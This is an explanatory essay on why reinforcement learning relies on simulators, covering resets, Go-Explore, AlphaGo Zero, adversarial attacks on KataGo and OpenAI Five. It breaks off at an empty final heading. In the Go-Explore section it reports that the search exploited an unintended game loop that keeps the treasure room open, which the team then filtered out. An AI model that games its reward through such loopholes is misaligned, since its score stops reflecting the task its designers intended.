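# Millions of simulated games versus trial and error in the real world

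## Background: what a simulated trial provides that a real one does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It receives a number that scores the result of its actions, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that score well. The method's best-known successes are in games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from 4.9 million games against itself, while OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, went through thousands of years of simulated play. All three lost an enormous number of games in training, and the losses harmed nobody. Engineers who want to train a robot, a car or a cooling plant by the same method cannot fail harmlessly so many times. They need either a substitute for those simulated failures or real trials, which bring expense and risk and, in medicine or on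 the road, may harm other people.

### Learning by trial and error

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) uses the example of a program that controls chemical dosing in a water-treatment plant. At each step, the program observes a *state* (such as the plant's sensor readings), picks an *action* (raise the dose, lower it or leave it alone) and receives a *reward*, a single number that might combine the cost of the chemicals with a penalty for dirty water. The plant then moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly by chance. The rule that turns states into actions is called the *policy*, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. One run from a starting state to an end is an *episode*, or trial.

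The aim is a policy that collects a lot of reward over a whole trial, which can mean accepting a poor reward now for a better one later. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, write the standard objective as an average over everything chance can do:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

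Here π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t and H the length of the trial. The sum inside the brackets is the *return*. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

None of this tells the program what any dose does to the water. It can find out only by trying doses, including some that turn out badly. Taking actions with unknown results in order to learn from them is called *exploration*. Without it, the program would settle into the first tolerable habit it found, so it has to explore some of the time and use what it has learned the rest of the time. Textbooks call the problem of balancing the two the exploration-exploitation dilemma. In a real water plant, every dose the program tries goes into water that people use.

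Exploration gets much harder when rewards are rare or misleading. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Survivors are few, so the robot may take thousands of actions without any reward. If its designers also penalise damage to the robot, which sounds sensible, it first learns to stay put, because moving leads to damage long before it leads to a survivor.

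### Four things a simulator gives away

Vandergrift and colleagues define a simulator as software that implements an environment's dynamics and in which interactions have no consequences. The software records transitions and rewards, but nothing physically happens, so there are no real costs or risks, and nothing is irreversible.

The most obvious advantage of simulation is speed. A plant controller that acts every five minutes needs more than nine years to take a million actions. Ecoffet and colleagues' program needed an average of 640 million frames to solve the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game, in the runs where it succeeded. That is about four months of continuous play at the console's normal speed, but one machine with 22 processor cores simulated it in 10.8 hours.

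Anyone can run a thousand copies of a simulator at once, and a single agent can learn from all of them. An agent running a real water plant has only that plant to learn from. Even when a recommendation system serves many users at once, Vandergrift and colleagues count all the users together as one environment, so a parallel copy would mean a second platform with its own users.

A simulator also allows *resets*. The experimenter can save the exact state of the software and resume from it later. From that state, the agent can take the same action ten times and see ten possible outcomes. A person can carry a robot back to its starting mark, but Vandergrift and colleagues treat that as one more event in the world. It takes time, and it does not repair a scratched gripper or recharge the battery.

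Failures in simulation are also harmless. Mehra and colleagues relied on this in a method that restarts the agent at states taken from an expert's successful runs. They favoured states from which the agent's trials tended to end early, reasoning that few actions are safe there and the agent needs the practice. Their test world, Lava Bridge, is a maze with two large areas joined by a narrow passage, which is flanked by pits of lava that end the trial. The agent learned from less experience than rival methods that had fifteen times as much expert data. Using this method with a physical robot would mean repeatedly carrying it back to the edge of a pit and letting it fall in.

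### Why returning to the same state helps

Those ten outcomes from one state are the basis of a mathematical argument that resets are more than a convenience.

Many learning algorithms use a value function Q(x, a), which estimates the best return available after taking action a in state x. The correct Q(x, a) equals the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over what might happen next. A learner can therefore test a candidate function by squaring the difference between the two sides of this equation. But if the learner has seen only one outcome of each action, a correct estimate where outcomes are random can have the same squared difference as a wrong estimate where they are fixed. Suppose an action ends the trial and gives a reward of 0 or 1 on a coin toss. The correct value is 0.5, but any single outcome differs from it by 0.5, so the squared difference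 is 0.25. If another action always gives a reward of 1 and the candidate wrongly values it at 0.5, the squared difference is also 0.25. Repeating each action ten times from the same state would distinguish the two cases, but in a world with rich observations, an agent without resets may never see the same state twice.

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a theorem. They study a learner that may restart from any state it has already visited. *Local simulator access* is the technical name, and *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among several grades of access that go beyond ordinary learning, where every trial begins from the natural starting point. Their algorithm, SimGolf, draws many fresh outcomes at each state and action it meets, averages them, and discards every candidate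 value function whose gap stays too large. The number of trials it needs grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{H^5\, C^2 \log(|Q|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

up to logarithmic factors. H is again the length of a trial, |Q| the number of candidate functions, ε the shortfall from the best policy that one will tolerate and δ the permitted chance of missing that target. C measures how hard it is for one spread of states and actions to cover everything that different policies might reach. The bound is not small (halving ε multiplies it by sixteen), but it is polynomial, and it requires only that the correct function be somewhere among the candidates. Earlier guarantees for this class of problems, without resets, needed considerably stronger assumptions.

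This result proves less than the paper's title might suggest. Mhammedi and colleagues have a guarantee with resets that nobody has matched without them, but they only conjecture that no algorithm could. SimGolf is also computationally inefficient, and their more practical algorithm needs stronger assumptions. The trained policy does not need the simulator, which matters for anyone who hopes to use it elsewhere.

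### Solving a simulator, or standing in for the real thing

Vandergrift and colleagues mainly argue that researchers use simulators for two different purposes and rarely say which. Sometimes the simulator is itself the problem they want to solve, as when an engineer wants the best controller for a model of a planned wastewater plant, or a games researcher wants the strongest Go player. At other times the simulator stands in for *learning in deployment*, where the agent learns inside a single environment that nobody can rewind or copy, and where the rewards and losses along the way are real.

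When the goal is to solve the simulator, any trick is allowed, and the sensible score is the quality of the best policy found at any point, because a saved copy can be loaded if training later goes wrong. When the agent learns while running a real plant, the sensible score is the reward collected during learning, because that is what the plant's owner gets. The same run can do very well on one score and very badly on the other. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for fifty million steps in each of 20 runs, and performance rose and then collapsed. The best checkpoint would satisfy someone who only wanted to solve the simulator, but the same agent running a plant would have become worse at its job as it learned.

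A real trial is more like a simulated one when early mistakes do little harm. A factory might have an engineer supervise a new robot while it first learns, and start counting its results only afterward. Vandergrift and colleagues accept that scoring only the later part would then be reasonable.

Tuning also takes advantage of the simulator, though less visibly. Learning algorithms have settings that must be chosen before training; Rainbow, a well-known Atari algorithm, has 25. Experimenters usually try many combinations, keep the best and discard the other runs. In deployment, the bad combinations would also have run the plant, and the resulting losses would count. Published scores also tend to come from test runs in which the experimenter freezes the policy and switches exploration off. Vandergrift and colleagues measured how much this raises the scores of two standard algorithms and found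 a modest gap, though they expect a larger one where a single exploratory action can wreck a trial.

Two of their experiments directly test the advantages of a simulator. PQN is a recent algorithm that can learn from as many as 1,024 copies of a simulator at once. They ran it on Asterix, a miniature Atari-style game, with 128 copies and then with one, for five million steps and with 30 random seeds per version. With one copy it learned far more slowly. Performance also dropped when they left the other settings unchanged, and to fix that they had the single copy gather 4,096 steps before each update, so that every update used as much data as before. Part of the gap comes from how their charts count steps. One step in all 128 copies counts as a single step, so the parallel version has seen 128 times as much data at any given point. But a controller in a real plant has the same disadvantage,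 because it can collect data from only one plant, so a practitioner who picked PQN for its published speed would lose that speed without the simulator.

The other experiment tests resets to a chosen state, which simulators allow but people leave unused. In MountainCar, a small benchmark in which a car has to get up a hill, Vandergrift and colleagues compared ordinary PPO training with a version that they periodically restarted from a random state during the first two million steps, then trained without these resets for two million more. The version with resets overtook the ordinary one soon after the resets stopped, and ended up with the better policy. The researchers drew the restart positions from a range near the goal because experience there would be informative. The gain therefore comes from resets together with a person's knowledge of where the goal is, and the experiment does not separate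 the two. It adequately shows that a common algorithm can be improved this way, but it is a weak measure of what resets alone contribute.

### Go-Explore and the argument over cheating

Go-Explore, which a team at Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018, is the standard example of a method that depends on resets. The team aimed it at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. Ordinary algorithms had scored 2,500 points or less, even with up to 22 billion frames of practice. Methods that give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states had scored around 11,500.

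Ecoffet and colleagues thought the bonus methods had two weaknesses. An agent can wander off from a promising area and, having used up the bonuses on the way there, never find its way back. And when it does try to return, the random actions mixed in for the sake of exploration knock it off a path that allows no mistakes. Go-Explore deals with both by brute memory:

1. Shrink each game frame to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels, and treat frames that look the same at that size as one "cell". Keep an archive of all cells visited and of how the program reached them.
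2. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those with few visits.
3. Go back to it by loading the saved state of the game.
4. Press random buttons for 100 frames, mostly repeating the last one, and add any new cells or better routes to the archive.

This loop uses no neural network. Because the game was deterministic, the program could also return to a cell by replaying the button presses that first led there, but loading saved states cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports that loading saved states was 45 times faster on the first level.

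The search produces a long list of button presses that fails if anything in the game shifts by a moment. A second phase therefore trains a neural network on a version of the game with randomness added. It starts the network close to the end of the recorded route and, once the network can finish from there, moves the start further back. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points. When the cells also encoded the character's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand, the average was 666,474. A search this thorough can also find moves that the game permits but its designers did not intend. This one found a sequence that keeps the treasure room open indefinitely, and in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the top-scoring route used it. The team had to filter those routes out.

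Within a day, Irpan (2018) published a criticism that praised the idea but objected to the comparison with the earlier record-holder. That system had coped with randomness throughout training and had never restarted from a chosen state. Go-Explore searched without randomness, and both its search and its second phase relied on such restarts. In his view this put "a large asterisk" on the result. He also doubted that one can solve a problem without randomness first and make the solution robust to it later. For example, an archer might choose between a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. The tiny one is the better target when there is no wind, but in strong gusts the archer needs to switch to the wide one, because more practice at the tiny one won't help.

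The Uber team quickly addressed one criticism, that the rival scores came from a harsher test in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action whatever the player does. By mid-December Lehman and colleagues had retrained under that rule and still reported averages of 33,836 points without the extra game knowledge and 281,264 with it. They continued to defend resets, arguing that some problems require an agent to cope with randomness only in final use, while others require it during learning as well. For the first kind, they saw no reason not to use what a simulator offers. They added that hardly anyone, themselves included, had thought hard about which kind Montezuma's Revenge was supposed to represent.

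Irpan had written that a solution with randomness at every stage of training and no control over the starting state would be worth attention. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that comes close to this. It uses no saved states and instead returns to old cells by playing the game with a learned policy. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, a still harder game, and beat the previous best on both. The version with resets, given the same kind of game knowledge, averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571, or about eighteen and five times as much. These factors are only a rough guide to how much saved states help, because the two versions differ in other ways too and the scores of the one without resets were still climbing when training stopped.

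The same paper also describes a simulated robot arm task that is closer to practical use. The arm had to pick up an object and place it on a particular shelf, and it was rewarded only for success. PPO received no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore, which restored saved states, reliably found solutions, and its second phase turned them into dependable policies in 99% of cases.

Vandergrift and colleagues attribute the quarrel to the confusion they describe. If the Go-Explore team had said it wanted the highest Atari scores, resetting would not have been cheating. That seems right, though it settles the matter by definition. Irpan's deeper worry was whether the method would be useful where nobody can save the game, and only the version without resets is relevant to that question.

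### Is the distinction too obvious to need stating?

Vandergrift and colleagues list several objections to their own position, and the most natural is that readers can tell from context what a simulator is for. They agree that this is sometimes true. Nobody who trains a controller on a simulated tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, is treating it as a toy. But some researchers treat the collection of Atari games as a test of general learning ability, while others treat it as a set of puzzles to crack. The purpose of Minecraft in the work on Dreamer, a system that learned to play the game, is also unclear. Dreamer's designers took great trouble to have it learn its own model of the game, which would be odd if the aim were only to beat Minecraft, because the game itself would be a more accurate model. Yet Dreamer trains on 64 copies of Minecraft at once. The Go-Explore team's admission from 2018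 is perhaps better evidence than either example that context is not always enough, since the team had not settled the question themselves.

A second objection holds that everybody already knows reinforcement learning does worse in the real world. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that better algorithms can reduce the usual causes, such as slow computation or sensors that capture only part of the environment, but no algorithm will ever let an agent copy the world on demand. They accept that some people would rather use whatever gives the fastest results now and close the gaps later. They ask only that these people state which parts of the method depend on the simulator, so that whoever tries to close the gap knows where it is. They admit that this hardly counts as disagreement.

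Vandergrift and colleagues separate the first use of simulators from *sim2real*, though others might group them together. Sim2real means training a policy in simulation and then moving it to a physical machine, as OpenAI did with a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube. The simulator has to resemble the machine, and any mismatch, called the *reality gap*, reduces performance. But many simulators are worth solving even when no physical machine is involved. As examples, they cite searches for ways that molecules dock with proteins and for faster methods of matrix multiplication. They still think clearer labels would help sim2real engineers, because they need an algorithm that exploits the simulator in the first stage and one that can work without it in the second.

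Vandergrift and colleagues also reject the last objection, which comes from purists who think that the field should study only learning in deployment and that relying on a simulator is bad experimental design. They point to poker and Go. Go is the clearest case because the software uses the same rules as the real game, so what a program learns in the simulator applies directly to real play.

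## AlphaGo Zero: 4.9 million games under exact rules

Chinook, which won the man-machine world championship at checkers in 1994, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, learned very little from playing. Their strength came mainly from search, stored positions and human judgement about what makes a position good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how such chess programs work. Experts list the features that matter, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and the program scores a position by weighting these and adding them up. It then searches possible continuations, skipping any it can prove worse than one it has already found. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A book of openings supplies the first moves, and precomputed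 tables supply perfect play once few pieces remain.

This approach worked poorly for backgammon because dice add too many possibilities to search. There are 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, which makes several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned by playing against itself instead. TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated the outcome of a position, and it chose moves for both sides by picking the one with the best estimate. After each move it shifted its earlier estimates toward the newer one, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. It began with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves, while human games last 50 or 60. A version whose only input was the raw board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000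 games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features and trained for longer, for 1.5 million games according to the lecture notes *TD-Gammon*. The last version that Tesauro reports on lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, with a version of AlphaGo that had first studied human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and no human games.

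AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. It takes a board position s (with the recent moves) and gives two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 look-aheads, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each look-ahead starts from the current position and follows a line of imagined moves. At every position along the line, it takes the move a with the highest value of

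$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier look-aheads reached through this move. P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves with a high probability and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

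Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 40% and a quiet move 5%. The first look-aheads will mostly follow the capture. If they keep reaching poor positions, Q for the capture falls and the search turns to the quiet move, which might end up with 1,000 of the 1,600 look-aheads. The program converts these counts into new probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks moves at random in proportion to the counts. After that, it plays the most-tried move. It also adds some noise to the network's probabilities at the current position, so that any legal move might be tried.

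A game ends when both sides pass, when one side resigns or after 722 moves. The result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program stores each position together with π and z, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the estimate v toward the actual result. The second pulls p toward the search's probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small (its c is a different constant). The network learns to produce in one pass roughly what previously took 1,600 look-aheads. The next search then starts from better guesses and gets further.

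After every 1,000 training steps, a saved copy of the network being trained plays 400 games against the best network so far, and replaces that network only if it wins more than 55% of them. The best network then plays the next batch of 25,000 games against itself.

### Whole games and look-aheads

The first training run produced 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing four games a day would need about 3,400 years to play as many. Assuming a game lasts 200 moves, the program takes 80 seconds to play one, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, pointed out in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* that roughly five million games is "vastly more" than Lee had played to become a champion.

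The figure of 4.9 million is also a slight undercount. The run made 700,000 training updates and saved about 700 copies of the network along the way, whose test matches add another 280,000 games. Silver and colleagues also used a network from a preliminary run to help choose the search settings. A learner with one real plant would have to count both the tests and the preliminary run as trials.

The look-aheads are a second kind of simulated trial, and there were far more of them than games. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 look-aheads a move, each game contains 320,000 look-aheads, and the whole run about 1.6 trillion. A look-ahead is a much smaller trial than a game, because it usually stops long before the end and uses the network's own estimate in place of the result. But it requires more of the environment. To play whole games, the program only needs to be able to start again from an empty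 board, which two people can do with real stones. For the look-aheads, it has to take a position from the middle of a game, try a line of moves, restore the position exactly and try another, 1,600 times before it commits to a move.

Exact rules make this possible. When Silver and colleagues list the human knowledge in the system, the first item is "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The search uses the rules to find the legal moves, to work out the position after each one and to score any line that reaches the end of a game. Go also has no dice, so the program needs to try a move from a given position only once to know exactly where it leads. (MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searched inside a model that it had learned.)

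The finished program also needs the look-aheads, so it still uses its simulator during matches. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after the longer of its two training runs. The same network without search reached only 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. We can't tell from this comparison how good the network would have become if the team had also removed search from training, since search supplied half of what the network learned from.

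### What the games bought

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, under the same time limits as Lee's match. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games, which would take the same four-games-a-day player nearly 20,000 years. That program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features.

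Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to imitate strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The supply of human games is fixed, and a network that imitates them perfectly plays like the people who played them. Self-play has neither limit, as long as trials require only computing time.

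The method was not specific to Go. Later in 2017 Silver and colleagues applied a simplified version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with nearly the same settings for all three. It made 800 look-aheads per move and used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games.

| Game | Training games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
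| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs of the older, hand-built type. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so practice had made AlphaZero much better at choosing which positions to examine. But this took an enormous amount of practice, averaging more than 1,300 games a second in the chess run.

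### Why Go has no reality gap

AlphaGo Zero had no reality gap, because it trained on the same game it played in its matches, apart from a small difference in scoring. It trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a convention for computers that gives every final position a definite score, because human rules leave the result unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The matches used Chinese rules. The difference evidently did little harm, since AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0.

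Few other problems have rules as exact as Go's. Domingos contrasted the game's defined rules with a busy street, where a robot-controlled car must handle unpredictable pedestrians and ambiguous shadows. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Those problems obey physical laws, but none has a complete set of rules, a page or two long, that a program can run forwards and backwards without error.

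Even in Go, the rules do not determine how an opponent will play. AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself but plays matches against others.

### Do millions of games cover the game?

Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Even if each of the 1.6 trillion look-aheads had reached a different position, AlphaGo Zero would have visited only about one in 10^160. Nearly everything it does in a new game therefore depends on how well the network generalises from positions in its games against itself.

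In self-play, any weakness that is easy to find should lose games until training removes it. Mathematicians can prove that in idealised versions of self-play, the players converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this holds in practice for KataGo, the strongest Go program open to the public. KataGo learns by a loop like AlphaZero's and plays far better than any human.

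Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could not inspect KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and its tree search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left a few stray stones in areas that KataGo had all but won, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp-Taylor scoring those areas no longer counted for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo had trained under exactly these rules, so its losses were more than a quibble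 about scoring. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second round of training, against the patched program, produced an adversary that exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but takes none. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

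This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 look-aheads per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At ten million look-aheads, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. One likely reason is that the same network evaluates the position at the end of each look-ahead, so the search repeats the network's mistake until the capture is close enough for the search to reach.

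The adversary loses to amateurs, so it is hard to argue that Wang and colleagues had simply trained a stronger program. People can also learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without any software. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

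The attackers did have the unusual advantage of practicing without risk against a copy of KataGo that did not adapt, and they used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training had. KataGo had been in public use for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A challenger with only a few games would probably not have found the attack, but once someone has found it by practicing on a copy, anyone can use it against the original.

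Other Go programs have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 look-aheads. Human players have since used the cyclic attack against several other strong programs.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

The obvious remedy is to train the program on the positions it misplays. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. These resets gave KataGo practice in positions that ordinary self-play would hardly ever have reached. This worked at first, and by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated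 KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games with a slightly altered version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this defence at later stages and tried two more. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and in each round the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness, because a local rule for judging whether a group is safe could fail on large rings. Newly trained attackers beat every defence.

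| Defence | New attack | Look-aheads per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from an attacker outside the series | 512 | 81% |
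| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which is new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position blocks the recapture. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks such moves as illegal. The simulator applied the rule correctly, but the network still failed to learn its consequence in this situation.

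These defences partly worked. The attacker that had won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 look-aheads, and it made no further progress at that level. After nine rounds the defender also beat every earlier attacker nearly all the time. But it had learned to counter those particular attacks without learning the general idea. The new attacks differ from the old ones mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against all of these attacks from a short explanation.

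The vision transformer also failed, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may learn a flawed way of judging groups that the opponent never exploits. They have not shown this directly, and they acknowledge that the cause may be deep learning more generally. If they are right about self-play, several million more games of the same kind would do little to fix KataGo's weakness, even if they took little computing power.

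They think a program might become safe after training against enough different attacks, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. Finding the attacks takes much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers used 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a game-playing agent makes mistakes, without training an attacker. If it works on Go, it might reduce the computing needed to find attacks.

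No later study seems to report a Go program that withstands freshly trained attackers. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds a related weakness in self-play agents for small card games and several other tasks. The attacker removes some of the agent's available actions at important moments, and the agents do not recover with further training. This is weaker evidence than the KataGo games, because a Go opponent cannot take away legal moves. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, instead of a single copy of the agent. Wang and colleagues expect this to need more computing than plain self-play.

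## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: thousands of years of video-game play

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are strategy video games that professionals play for large prizes. In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, a "hero", who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. StarCraft II usually has two players, who each gather resources, build bases and command an army that can include hundreds of units. In 2019 OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the Dota 2 world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's top league.

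### Why these games take more experience than Go

Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, players in both video games see only the area around their own units and buildings and have to guess at the rest. An opponent's actions three minutes ago may be the best clue to what is coming, so both systems use a network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next.

These games also involve many more decisions. A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts this at about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with 150 moves in Go. Each decision is a choice among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. StarCraft games last only around ten minutes, but *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin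 and colleagues) counts about 10^26 possible choices at each step, because a player can give hundreds of types of order to any group of units.

The result arrives only at the end, and nothing in it shows which of the 20,000 decisions lost the game. Discounting makes this worse. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead an agent effectively looks by

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where T is the game time per step (0.133 seconds) and γ is the discount factor. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, H is about 13 seconds, which is useless for a plan that takes ten minutes to pay off. OpenAI Five trained for long periods with γ near 0.9993, or about three minutes. When the team took a skilled agent and continued its training with longer horizons, it kept improving up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. But a longer horizon mixes the effect of each action with the effects of thousands of others,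 and it takes a lot of games to average those out.

AlphaGo Zero's search helped with this by producing better move probabilities for every position it met. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no search. Search needs an exact starting position, which players in these games don't have, and a fast simulator. Dota 2's software takes milliseconds to advance the game by one frame, according to OpenAI (2018), while a Go program needs nanoseconds per move.

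### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five learned by *policy gradient*, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, along with an estimate of the reward to come. After a stretch of play, training compares the estimate with the reward that actually followed. The difference, A, is positive if an action turned out better than expected, and training then makes that action more likely. If A is negative, training makes it less likely. The team used PPO, the same algorithm as in the MountainCar experiment, which maximises the average of

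$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the agent took an action that had a 10% probability, and it worked well. Raising that probability to 12% increases the formula's value, but raising it further doesn't. So one lucky fight can't change the policy much, and large changes have to come from many games.

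The network started from random weights and learned only through self-play. A separate copy controlled each of the five heroes on a team. The network played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older versions, so that it could still beat strategies it no longer used.

These games ran at about half their normal speed. Berner and colleagues found that this let them run slightly more than twice as many games on the same machines, which increased the total amount of play. The amount of play therefore came entirely from the number of copies, which ran on 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores. (The background section described how much more slowly PQN learned with a single copy.) OpenAI Five also didn't need saved positions from the middle of a game, only the ability to start new games repeatedly.

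The method had to discard nearly all its data after one use, which suits simulation, where gathering more experience takes only computing time. At first, the machines waited for a game to end before sending its data to training. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of network updates old, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 34 seconds of play. The team also tested reusing data, in small runs that covered only the early stages of training. Using each piece two or three times could make learning half as fast, and the run with the most reuse, about six times, stalled at a level below a simple hand-written bot. Part of this may be due to less varied data, because the team increased reuse by running fewer games.

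### Shaped rewards and randomised games

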